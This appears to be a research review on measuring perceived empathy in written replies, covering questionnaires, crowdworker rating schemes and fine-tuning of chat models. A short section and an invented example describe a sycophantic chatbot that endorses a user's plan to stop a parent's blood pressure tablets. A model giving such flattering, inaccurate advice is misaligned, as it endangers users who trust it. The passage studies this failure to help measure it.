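# Measuring perceived empathy in text-based conversation and training language models to improve it

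## What does it mean for a written reply to be perceived as empathetic?

Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reply or its writer seems to the recipient or another reader, regardless of what the writer feels. Psychologists have long measured it in conversations between people, often patients and their doctors or therapists, and computer scientists now measure it in chatbots. Researchers have argued about what "empathy" means since Edward Titchener introduced the English word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023, *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*). Some definitions centre on feeling, such as sympathy or sorrow on another's behalf, while others centre on understanding another person's situation, being able to convey that understanding, and intending to help.

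Developers can train the language models behind chatbots to write replies that people find more empathetic. Whether those replies are also true is a different matter, and an invented example shows why the two need separate measurement. A worried user writes to a chatbot about their mother. Her blood pressure tablets leave her dizzy and tired, the user hates to see it, and they think she should stop taking them to be spared the side effects. Suppose the right advice is that she should not stop before speaking to her doctor or pharmacist. The chatbot might send any of these four replies, all invented:

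| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm tone** | "It's hard to watch your mum feel this ill, and of course you want to spare her. Please don't let her stop the tablets on her own, though. Ring her doctor or pharmacist today. A different dose or drug may help." | "It's hard to watch your mum feel this ill, and of course you want to spare her. Let her stop the tablets. She deserves a rest from all this." |
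| **Plain tone** | "She should not stop the tablets on her own. Ring her doctor or pharmacist today. A different dose or drug may help." | "She can stop the tablets. The side effects will go away." |

The two warm replies open with the same sentence, so a reader who judges by tone might well find them equally empathetic, although one could seriously harm the mother. The plain replies also match in tone, but only one is right.

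Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use this separation to score chatbots in *FIGS*, a test of how they hold up over a whole conversation. One scale covers whether the model's judgments follow the evidence, and the other covers whether it acknowledges what the user has shared. They worry about warm replies that are wrong, but also about correct replies that read as cold. A test that treats every acknowledgment of feeling as a fault pushes models towards the second kind, which they call the "paternalism trap". They also point out that sympathy can be inaccurate. A reply that calls a merely frustrated user "traumatized" misstates what the user said, even if the advice that follows is sound.

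### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

In everyday speech, "empathy" can mean three things. Felt empathy is what the writer feels or grasps about the other person. Expressed empathy is wording that a coder (someone who labels text by fixed rules) can identify as showing concern or understanding. Perceived empathy is the impression the wording leaves on the reader. In the warm replies above, the clause about how hard it is to watch is expressed empathy. The same clause produces perceived empathy if the user feels understood, but little of it if the user finds the clause glib.

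The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard drew a similar distinction in a theory of therapy. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) describes three phases: person A resonates inwardly with what B is expressing, A tries to convey that understanding, and B becomes aware of being understood, or does not. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) describes where this process can break down. A therapist may follow a client closely but say nothing, because the client is pressing anxiously on and an interruption would hurt. The therapist may not find the words, or the client may hear something other than what the therapist meant. Barrett-Lennard calls these breakdowns "slippage", and they mean that a measure of one phase cannot replace a measure of another.

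Barrett-Lennard's second phase is stricter than expressed empathy in that it requires an inner response. If A merely repeats B's words back in a concerned manner without one, he does not count it as empathy. A coder cannot check for an inner response from a transcript, and the problem is worse with a chatbot. Concannon and Tomalin distinguish "inherent" empathy, a speaker's actual capacity, from perceived empathy, and they know of no way to measure inherent empathy in a dialogue system, which leaves researchers with only the text and people's reactions to it.

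Coders disagree more about which kinds of wording count as empathetic than about grammar. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) count three kinds in a reply's favour: questions that invite the other person to say more, statements that affirm their feelings, and paraphrases that show understanding. Three kinds count against it: unsolicited advice, turning the talk to oneself, and playing down the other's feelings. A coder using this list could mark down both correct replies to the worried user, who announced a plan and never asked for advice. Chatbot users may see such advice as empathetic. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) presents a taxonomy drawn from users' own descriptions, with understanding, resonating and caring on the inner side of empathy, and expressing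 and helping on the outer side. If helping counts, then "Ring her doctor or pharmacist today" is empathetic, even in a plain tone.

So it matters who judges the reply. A first-person rating comes from the speaker (in the example, the chatbot), a second-person rating from the speaker's conversation partner (the worried user), and a third-person rating from an outsider who reads the transcript. Any number of outsiders can rate the same transcript, but only the user can give the second-person rating.

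In *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) collected all three for conversations between people. They had pairs of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read a distressing news article. Each worker reported their own feelings about the article, chatted with the other about it, and then rated how empathetic the other had seemed. Other workers later rated each turn, meaning one message by one participant. The ratings differ in what they are about as well as who gives them, since the first-person report concerned feelings towards the people in the news and the partner's rating concerned behaviour in the chat.

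A chatbot's first-person rating of its own empathy is nearly useless. When Concannon and Tomalin asked BlenderBot3, a chatbot released in 2022, whether it was empathetic, it replied that of course it was. Its training may have made that answer likely whether or not it was true. Concannon and Tomalin therefore reserve the word "perceived" for second- and third-person judgments.

### The parts of empathy

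A reader may find a reply empathetic for any of several reasons. Kumar and colleagues follow a common division of empathy into three parts. Affective empathy is sharing another person's emotion while remaining aware of the difference between oneself and them. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding that emotion. Motivational empathy is caring about the other person and being willing to make an effort for their sake. If the worried user had written to a friend, the friend might feel some of the same worry, work out that helplessness lies behind the plan to stop the tablets, and offer to ring the pharmacy.

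Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, call much the same parts experience sharing, mentalizing and prosocial motivation. They describe mentalizing as explicit reasoning from everyday theories about how situations affect people, such as the theory that ice cream makes people happier than having a tooth drilled. Mentalizing takes time and attention, whereas experience sharing can happen quickly and without awareness. The parts usually work together, but the friend could share the user's anxiety without understanding its cause, or understand it exactly and not care.

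This definition doesn't carry over neatly to software. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three parts but defines them by what a user can observe, regardless of whether the program feels anything. The affective part is whether the user sees signs that the program has recognised their feelings correctly, and the cognitive part is whether it shows an understanding of their reasons and situation. The motivational part is based on conduct, such as showing interest or remembering what the user said earlier.

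Having feelings about another person's trouble is also not enough for empathy. Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade (1987), in *Distress and empathy*, distinguish two reactions to someone in need. In personal distress, the observer feels alarmed, upset or troubled. In empathic concern, which they call empathy, the observer feels sympathetic, moved, tender or warm. They argue that distress moves people to relieve their own discomfort, while empathic concern may move them to relieve the other person's need. A distressed friend might write "I can't bear to think about it", which is sincere but leaves the user to comfort the friend. Such a friend might also agree to the plan about the tablets just to end an upsetting conversation.

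Papers define empathy terms differently. *Distress and empathy* treats empathic concern as an emotion, while *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* uses the same phrase for the motivational part of empathy, the drive to act for others. Omitaomu and colleagues use "empathy" and "empathic concern" interchangeably when they survey their workers' feelings, so a high score on that survey indicates warm feeling rather than understanding. Empathic accuracy is a separate measure of how closely someone's reading of another person's thoughts and feelings matches what the other person reports.

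### Reading empathy from words alone

Concannon and Tomalin note that people talking face to face convey empathy by nodding, frowning and murmuring, and that a halting answer full of "um" can come across as deeply empathetic because the speaker is visibly moved. Typed text loses nearly all of these cues, and emoji or "lol" are rough substitutes.

In 1992, Joseph Walther developed the view that people translate feeling into words when they communicate by text. *Let me count the ways* (Walther, Loh and Granka, 2005) examines the rival view, that text-based communication carries no feeling. AURA Lab's *Social Information Processing Theory* summarizes Walther's view: people want to form impressions of one another whatever the channel, so when tone, gaze and posture are missing, they use the cues they still have. Readers likewise treat word choice, the order of sentences and the details a writer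 picks up as evidence of attention and care.

The wording of a reply can create an impression of understanding. In January 2023, Concannon and Tomalin collected two voice assistants' replies to "I'm feeling anxious". Amazon's Alexa created this impression by saying it was sorry the user was going through this and suggesting a break. Microsoft's Cortana said it was not able to help with that.

Readers who infer empathy from wording can err in either direction. Kumar and colleagues observe that a phrase which affirms someone's feelings in one context can sound patronising in another. One worried son or daughter might find "Of course you want to spare her" kind, while another might find it formulaic, and neither has a facial expression to check it against. Wording is also the only thing a developer can change directly.

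### How developers fine-tune a chat model

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the program repeatedly picks a token and adds it to the text. Training sets the weights. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the first stage, in which the model predicts the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights in response to mistakes, and says development has several stages.

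After the first stage of training, a model continues text, so it might respond to the worried user's message by writing more of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how developers then use instruction fine-tuning to teach the model to respond to requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which here are requests paired with good replies. If those replies are warm, openings like "I'm so sorry to hear that" become more probable after a sad message.

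Developers can also train on preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to score the preferred kind higher, and developers then train the chat model to write replies that score well. Both methods change weights that help produce both tone and content, so a developer who wants to change only the tone has to check whether the advice has changed too.

### Accuracy, honesty and sycophancy

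A model's advice is inaccurate if it contains false claims, dishonest if it doesn't match the beliefs the model otherwise indicates, and sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or good judgement.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) draws the first distinction by calling a system "honest" if it states only what it believes and "truthful" if it states only, or almost only, what is true. "Truthful" here corresponds to accuracy. To apply the distinction, researchers must establish what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the question presses it to lie, and compares that answer with what the model says under pressure.

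The warm, wrong reply is inaccurate whatever produced it. To judge its honesty, a researcher would have to ask the same model several times, in neutral terms, whether a patient should stop blood pressure tablets without speaking to a doctor. If the answer is no each time, the reply to the worried user contradicted the model's belief. If the answer is yes each time, the reply was honest but mistaken. If the answers vary, the model has no settled belief to compare with the reply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model believes. Ren and colleagues also score accuracy on the belief instead of the statement, so a model whose belief was correct would count as accurate even if it gave the dangerous advice.

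A popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is a model's tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) want a test that does not count warmth or agreement alone as sycophancy. They require that the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, that the reply moves towards it, and that this move compromises truthfulness, independent judgement or needed correction.

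By this test, the warm, correct reply is not sycophantic, because it acknowledges the user's feelings and still corrects the plan. The warm and curt wrong replies look equally sycophantic, since each adopts the user's view and drops the warning. A model that gives everyone the same bad advice is harder to classify, because it may just be mistaken about the medicine. One way to find out is to ask again without the user's opinion.

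## Why not simply ask people how empathetic they are?

Psychologists have often measured empathy by asking people to rate their own. A questionnaire is cheap, takes a few minutes, and is answered by the only person with direct access to the feeling. These self-ratings may fairly reflect how much empathy someone feels, but researchers have also used them as a proxy for skill at reading other people, and they may not match how empathetic someone's message seems to its recipient.

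### One questionnaire for the trait and one for the moment

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis introduced in 1980, measures empathy as a lasting trait. People read 28 statements and mark on a five-point scale how well each one describes them. The statements fall into four groups, each with its own score:

| Group | Typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | To understand my friends, I try to imagine how things look to them. |
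| Empathic concern | I often feel tenderness and concern for people worse off than I am. |
| Fantasy | I get caught up in the feelings of characters in novels. |
| Personal distress | Emergencies make me nervous and uneasy. |

Someone who panics easily and loves novels could get a high total without taking much interest in anyone else's point of view, so the four separate scores are more informative than their sum. Other questionnaires measure different things. Murphy (2019), in *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies*, found that measures of emotional empathy often differ widely in their items, and that none clearly captures more than one or two narrow aspects of it.

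Daniel Batson's scale measures a reaction at one moment, such as just after reading a sad news story. *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which people rate 14 feelings from 1 to 7. The score for empathic concern is the average for sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and softhearted. The score for personal distress is the average for worried, upset, troubled, perturbed, grieved, disturbed, alarmed and distressed. The two need separate scores because, as the Australian Psychological Society's *The power of empathy* notes, distress tends to hold people back from helping.

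Suppose a friend hears about the mother and her blood pressure tablets, and marks 6 each for sympathetic and compassionate, 5 each for moved and softhearted, and 4 each for tender and warm. The friend's concern score is the average of these six marks, which is 5. The score would be the same whether or not the friend understood why the user wanted to stop the tablets, and whether or not the friend wrote back.

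### How well people know their own empathy

To answer the Interpersonal Reactivity Index accurately, people need to know what they are usually like. In *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022) explain that this is harder than reporting a present emotion, because people have no current experience to consult and fall back on beliefs about themselves. A man who thinks he is a good listener will mark himself as one. If he misreads his friends and they are too polite to correct him, he has no reason to change his answer.

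In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability* (2019), Murphy and Lilienfeld combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants to test how well people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy predict their ability. Each study compared these ratings with performance on tasks that required people to recognise or infer what others thought or felt. The self-ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in performance, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Self-ratings of affective empathy, which concern sharing others' feelings rather than understanding them, predicted performance about as well.

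Some questionnaires could still be more strongly linked to particular skills than this low average suggests. Sunahara and colleagues tested this in three studies with a total of 2,376 participants, separating perspective-taking from the tendency to catch other people's positive or negative emotions. In one task, 1,473 people looked at photographs of eyes and picked one of four words for what each person was thinking or feeling. Self-rated perspective-taking correlated at 0.11 with their scores. In another, 841 people watched videos of speakers describing events in their lives and continuously rated how each speaker felt. The researchers measured empathic accuracy by comparing these ratings with the speakers' own, and none of the self-ratings predicted it.

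A different questionnaire better predicted how people scored on the photographs. Those who reported trouble identifying their own emotions scored lower. So self-report can provide some information about people's skill with others' feelings, but asking about that skill directly may be a poor way to measure it.

The tasks have weaknesses too. Choosing a word to describe the expression in a pair of eyes is very different from answering a worried message, and an unreliable test would lower the correlation no matter how good the questionnaire was. Still, a researcher who needs to know how well someone understands others should test them, because the questionnaire score is nearly useless for that purpose.

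People may also choose answers that make them look good. The admirable answer to most statements about perspective-taking or concern is obvious, and a crowdworker who has just read about a disaster can guess that they should rate "compassionate" highly. Omitaomu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their workers' reactions to the news were genuine, since the workers knew in advance that they would read about bad events.

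### What the other person notices

Even a sincere and accurate report of a feeling may not match what the other person sees. Omitaomu and colleagues had workers report their own feelings on Batson's scale. The correlation between a worker's reported concern and their partner's rating of their empathy was only 0.125 for the worker who started the conversation, and 0.35 for the other worker. The correlations for distress were 0.125 and 0.262, so partners also tended to give somewhat higher ratings to people who reported being more upset.

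Omitaomu and colleagues connect the low correlations with earlier evidence that people do not know how they come across. That explanation only partly fits, because the self-reports were about the people in the news. A worker who knew exactly how they came across in the chat could still have two different scores.

Even within a single conversation, therapists' ratings of their own empathy can differ from their clients' ratings of them. In the role-played therapy experiment reported in *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists focused either on the client's emotions or on finding solutions. On one empathy scale, therapists rated themselves higher on average when they focused on emotions (58.4) than when they focused on solutions (56.3), a statistically significant difference. Clients' average ratings of them were nearly the same in both conditions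 (58.4 and 58.2).

People also use rating scales differently. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients gave clinicians an average empathy score of 85.5, while the clinicians gave themselves 61.9, a gap that vanity cannot explain. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.12. Uniform strictness among clinicians would not explain this, because lowering every self-rating by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Clinicians may have differed in how strictly they judged themselves, or they may have misjudged how they came across. Only the patients' ratings were associated with the patients' anxiety and satisfaction after the consultation.

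Psychotherapy researchers have tested whose rating of a therapist's empathy best predicts how the client fares. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) combined results from 59 groups of clients, 3,599 people in all. The average correlation with the outcome of therapy was 0.32 for clients' ratings, 0.25 for outside observers' ratings and 0.20 for therapists' ratings of themselves. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, and only 11 results used therapists' self-ratings. Measures of empathic accuracy had the lowest average correlation, 0.08, based on only five results.

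Clients' empathy ratings may also have predicted outcomes better partly because some of the studies counted client satisfaction as an outcome, and a client who likes the therapist may give high marks for both empathy and satisfaction. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated the analysis with 82 groups and 6,138 clients. The overall correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.28, and ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than empathic accuracy did. Therapists' self-ratings therefore have some value, but these studies give no reason to prefer them when researchers can ask the client.

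### Predicting the questionnaire score from an essay

Computer scientists have used Batson's scale in a series of shared tasks, competitions in which several teams work on the same data. The organisers provided short essays that people had written after reading about harm to a person, a group or nature. Each writer had also filled in the scale, and the teams built programs to predict the writer's concern and distress scores from the essay.

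Giorgi and colleagues report the 2024 results as correlations between predicted and actual scores. The best of seven teams reached 0.523 for concern and 0.383 for distress. The organisers' own model, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa, did better, at 0.629 and 0.477, probably because they had also trained it on essays from earlier years. A correlation of 0.629 still leaves about 60% of the variation in concern unexplained, and the test set contained only 83 essays. A stronger model might predict the scores better, but it could not recover a feeling that the writer left out.

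Correlation also ignores a constant offset between predicted and actual scores. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* that predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with actual scores of 5, 6 and 7. They recommend a related measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when there is such an offset.

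### Replacing the writer's answers with a model's

Hasan and colleagues suspect that many of the questionnaire scores are wrong. One writer began an essay by saying their heart "just breaks" for people caught up in a war, but had a concern score of 1.0. Another recited the facts of a mining disaster and scored 7.0. To average exactly 1 or 7, a writer must give all six adjectives the same extreme rating, as a worker clicking straight down a column would. Llama 3 and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, scored the first essay above 6 and the second below 2.

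The researchers therefore used a language model to correct the training data. They gave it each essay with Batson's six adjectives and averaged the scores it returned. If the average differed from the writer's own score by more than a set threshold, they replaced the writer's score with the model's. They then trained RoBERTa on the mixed scores and tested its predictions against other writers' unaltered scores.

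Hasan and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for replacing writers' own scores on the combined 2022 and 2024 essays. Training on the writers' own scores gave a typical correlation of 0.536. Replacing a score only when the gap exceeded 4 points raised the correlation to 0.589, but replacing it at any difference lowered the correlation to 0.483.

A language model has access only to the essay, not to the writer's feelings, so the replacement scores might measure expressed empathy instead of the felt empathy they are meant to measure. The drop to 0.483 supports this objection, because RoBERTa became worse at predicting what writers reported when nearly all the training scores came from the language model. The gain from replacing only the scores with the widest gaps seems to count against the objection, since the test still used writers' own answers, but it does not show that the replaced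 answers were false. Some writers may have felt a great deal and written flatly. Their scores would be true but nearly impossible to predict from the text, and removing them could help RoBERTa learn the usual relationship just as removing careless answers would.

Hasan and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. First, the two language models' scores agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) and much less with the writers' scores. But two readers can agree about a text and both be wrong about its author. Second, for the 20 essays with the widest gaps, three co-authors chose between the two scores without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the language model's score for 18 of them. However, the co-authors were asked to pick the score that best fitted the empathy expressed in the essay,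 so empathy that the writer felt but didn't express could not count in favour of the writer's score.

The objection therefore largely holds. Replacing a few extreme scores is a reasonable way to deal with careless answers, but the more scores researchers replace, the more they measure expressed empathy. It would be better to question the writers again, or to look for signs of carelessness that do not depend on the essay. Replacement may also override some groups' answers more than others', because agreement between the language model and the writers varied widely with race, age and income. Hasan and colleagues had more success without changing the writers' answers. They added the 2022 essays, with scores from Llama 3, to the 2024 training data, and the correlation rose from 0.331 to 0.513. Adding the same essays with their writers' own scores raised it to 0.485.

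A more precise measure of expressed empathy would still not show how a reader perceives it. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott et al., 2023) found that therapists do not help clients simply by reflecting their words back to them. Timing and delivery also matter.

### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

Giving a chatbot the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire of 28 statements, would be little better than asking it outright whether it is empathetic. A developer could fine-tune it to get the maximum score without changing its replies to worried users. A developer could also make those replies much warmer while the questionnaire answers stayed the same.

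### Where self-report is still the right measure

Most of the evidence against self-report concerns its use as a proxy for something else. Murphy and Lilienfeld showed that self-ratings are a poor guide to ability, but this leaves open whether people can report their own concern. Batson's scale has an advantage here because people use it to rate what they are feeling at the time.

Self-reports also predict some behaviour. In *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, Nook and Zaki (2026) review studies in which self-reported empathic concern predicted helping more reliably than other parts of empathy. They also cite evidence that therapists who report more empathy deliver exposure therapy less well. Exposure therapy requires clients to face what they fear, and Nook and Zaki argue that a therapist who shares too much of a client's anxiety may offer reassurance that undermines the treatment.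 An outsider who judged only how caring the therapist sounded could miss this problem.

A study of how others' suffering affects people needs self-report, preferably collected soon after the event and with a check for careless answers. A study of whether recipients feel understood also needs self-report, but from the recipients.

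## How do crowdworkers rate empathy turn by turn?

A recipient can say at the end of a conversation whether they felt understood, but that single answer does not show which messages helped, so researchers pay crowdworkers to read the transcript and score each turn. Omitaomu and colleagues did this for *Empathic Conversations*, their collection of chats about distressing news.

### From recruitment to ratings

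The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. As a trial, 110 of them answered questions about their background and personality, read five news articles and wrote down their reactions. The researchers read the responses and admitted the 92 workers who had done the task properly. Of these, 75 later held conversations.

The 100 articles were the ones that had aroused the most empathy and distress in an earlier study. One reported a fuel tanker explosion in Mozambique that killed 73 people. Five pairs of workers discussed each article, for a total of 500 conversations. The task paid $1, plus a bonus of $1.50 for 15 to 20 turns or $2 for more. Conversations averaged 30 minutes, so workers earned about $5 to $6 an hour. Afterwards, each worker rated the other person's "genuine empathy" from 1 to 7, a phrase that could lead workers to guess what the other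 person felt.

The first two workers to accept a task became a pair, so the same people were often matched again, and one pair talked 11 times. One worker took part in 88 conversations, more than a sixth of the collection, so that person's writing style is heavily represented in the data.

The conversations took place in 2019, and crowdworkers rated the turns between 2020 and 2022. In each task, a worker scored every turn of one conversation on a single aspect, such as empathy. Other tasks covered the strength of the emotion, whether it was positive or negative, and how much the writer revealed about themselves. Separating the tasks makes a worker's rating of emotion less likely to influence their rating of empathy.

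Three workers rated each turn. Each task paid $0.25, plus a $0.75 bonus for good work, so rating all 500 conversations three times cost between $375 and $1,500 in pay. Crowdwork is attractive largely because it is cheap, but the low pay also gives raters a reason to hurry.

Omitaomu and colleagues count 5,821 turns in total, or fewer than 12 per conversation, although they describe a minimum of 15. Giorgi and colleagues later listed 11,166 turns for what appear to be the same 500 conversations. The lower figure may count a message and its reply as one turn, since one example in the original paper presents six messages as three turns.

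For empathy, raters judged whether the writer was taking on the feelings of "the suffering victim". If so, they rated how much the writer seemed to put themselves in the victim's shoes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They could choose "NA" if it was impossible to tell.

The victim is someone in the news story, not the chat partner. A worker who wrote movingly about the dead in Mozambique could score 5 while ignoring everything their partner said, and one who comforted an upset partner could score 1. The scores are third-person ratings of perceived empathy towards someone outside the conversation, so a developer who wants a chatbot to seem empathetic to its user should be wary of training on them.

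Even with this wording, workers had different ideas of what empathy meant. Omitaomu and colleagues say the main challenge of the turn ratings was finding a definition that everyone would understand the same way. Raters agreed less about empathy than about the other three aspects.

The raters were the same workers who had held the conversations. They already knew the task, but some of them rated conversations they had taken part in. These ratings make up less than 3% of the total, about what chance would produce if any of the 75 workers could receive any conversation (2 in 75 is 2.7%). Anyone using the data can remove them, because each turn has three ratings. It would be harder to remove the effect of a shared outlook, since people who have all written this kind of chat for pay may judge it differently from other readers.

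### The questions in other instruments

The task varies widely across five other sets of questions. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, about 25,000 conversations in which one crowdworker describes an emotional experience and another responds. The researchers trained chatbots on these conversations and asked other crowdworkers to rate the chatbots' replies. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a coding scheme for replies to people seeking help on TalkLife and Reddit.

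Yin, Jia and Wakslak (*AI can help people feel heard*, 2024) studied how a message affects its recipient. According to a news release from their university, USC, recipients reported how heard they felt. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 2025) list nine items from this work in a form that outside raters can answer. Xu and Jiang (*Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, 2024) examined customer service chats between people. Concannon and Tomalin adapted a scale for therapists to dialogue systems.

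| Instrument | Text to rate | What raters judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | A chatbot's reply | Whether it shows understanding of the feelings of the person describing the experience | 1 (not at all), 3 (somewhat), 5 (very much) |
| EPITOME | A reply, shown with the post it answers | Emotional reactions (warmth, compassion or concern); interpretations (understanding of feelings and experiences); explorations (attempts to learn more about them) | 0 (none), 1 (weak), 2 (strong) for each |
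| Yin and colleagues' items, for outside raters | A reply | Whether it would make the recipient feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; how much emotional support, practical support and effort the writer gave | 7 points for each |
| Xu and Jiang | Highlighted messages in a chat | Whether the rater, as the customer, would believe the agent was enthusiastic to help (engagement), understood the problem, sympathised properly and helped effectively | 5 steps, from strongly disagree to strongly agree |
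| Concannon and Tomalin | A whole conversation | Concern, expressiveness, acknowledgement of feelings, warmth, attunement to the user's inner world, understanding of the user's thinking, understanding of their feelings, acceptance of those feelings, responsiveness, and "fallacy avoidance" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extensively) for each |

The levels in EPITOME depend on how specific the wording is. Sharma and colleagues give example replies to someone about to have an anxiety attack. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation, while "This must be terrifying" is a strong one because it names the feeling. "What happened?" is a weak exploration, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is a strong one. A reply that contains only advice or facts scores 0 on every mechanism.

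"Fallacy avoidance" means that a program does not claim experiences it cannot have had. Concannon and Tomalin give the example of a chatbot that recommends chamomile tea because it helps when the chatbot can't sleep. Under EPITOME, describing a similar experience of one's own counts as a strong interpretation, which makes sense because EPITOME was meant for human writers. A chatbot that told the worried user "My mum had the same trouble with her tablets" would score higher on EPITOME and lower on Concannon and Tomalin's instrument.

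### Two instruments applied to the worried user

The four invented replies to the user whose mother takes blood pressure tablets show what these scales can miss. Both warm replies begin, "It's hard to watch your mum feel this ill, and of course you want to spare her." Under EPITOME, this is a strong interpretation (2) because it names what the user is going through. It is arguably also a weak emotional reaction (1) because it suggests concern without stating it. Neither reply asks a question, so each scores 0 for explorations and 3 out of 6 overall. The plain replies contain only advice and facts, so they score 0.

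When answering Xu and Jiang's questions, the rater imagines being the user instead of a customer. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Reply | EPITOME total | Engagement | Understanding | Sympathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, correct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Warm, wrong | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 or 4 |
| Plain, correct | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
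| Plain, wrong | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 or 4 |

EPITOME cannot distinguish safe advice from dangerous advice, and was not designed to. The helpfulness question might, but only if the rater knows about the medicine. A rater who doesn't, and who imagines being someone who hopes for permission to stop the tablets, could well agree that the dangerous advice helped.

### One broad question or several narrow ones

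Raters can answer a single question about empathy quickly, and they can base their answer on whatever struck them. Rashkin and colleagues had 221 workers rate replies in sets of ten, with each reply coming from a randomly chosen model. They collected at least 100 ratings per model, which gave each model's average a standard error of about 0.1. This is a sensible way to compare models, but one worker's score for one reply is weak evidence of how empathetic that reply is.

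A broad question also makes raters supply their own definition of empathy. Concannon and Tomalin criticise a similar item in a later study, which asked whether the speaker understands others' feelings and fully shows it. A rater who believes that machines understand nothing could give every chatbot a low score, however empathetic its replies sound.

Narrower questions reduce this problem, but raters need to learn how to answer them. Sharma and colleagues hired eight crowdworkers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and trained them with ten practice examples, a phone call and feedback on further ratings. They dropped two people whose practice ratings were too poor and kept checking the others' work. Raters also had to highlight the words that justified each score, so a researcher could see why a reply scored well.

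Few crowdsourcing projects put in this much effort, and Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers doing small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. Concannon and Tomalin's scale has ten items, each with a description of up to several sentences, so it would probably suit trained raters better. It still needs a validation study.

Asking raters more questions does not always provide more information, because their answers can overlap. Kumar and colleagues had three experts rate conversations on Yin and colleagues' nine items. For eight of the nine, scores on the other items predicted more than 90% of the variation in an expert's scores. Someone who thinks a reply would make the recipient feel validated will usually also think it would make them feel affirmed, accepted and seen.

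The choice of questions also determines what counts as empathy. Advice alone scores 0 under EPITOME. Kumar and colleagues count unsolicited advice as a fault, while Xu and Jiang include helpfulness as a part of perceived empathy. They concede that helpfulness is not directly related to empathy, but argue that it affects how empathetic an agent seems when the customer has a problem to solve. In their data, raters' satisfaction with the whole conversation correlated at 0.58 with helpfulness and only 0.10 with sympathy. If a developer averaged the four scores, a chatbot could seem to become more empathetic just by solving more problems.

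### A turn alone or in context

"Ring her doctor or pharmacist today" looks brusque by itself, but it may read as concern after several messages in which the chatbot has listened to the user. Omitaomu and colleagues ran several pilots and chose to show raters the conversation history and give them a separate task for each aspect, because this produced the most consistent ratings.

Context matters less for some of the wording that EPITOME covers. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict their raters' labels, once with the posts that the replies answered and once without them. Leaving out the posts lowered the model's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights rare and common labels equally, by between 0.2 and 8 points, depending on the behaviour and the website. Much of expressed empathy is therefore recognisable from the reply alone, but raters need to see the original post to judge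 whether the reply suits the person who wrote it.

A rater who scores every turn of a conversation also carries impressions from one turn to the next. After three kind messages, they may read a curt fourth one generously. The recipient might do the same, so this is not necessarily a flaw, but it means that ten scores from one rater are not independent. A statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of the results.

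Xu and Jiang avoided this by having raters judge one sampled passage from each of about 1,800 conversations. The conversations averaged 41 messages, so these ratings cannot show how an agent's apparent empathy changes during a chat.

### Scores or a choice between two replies

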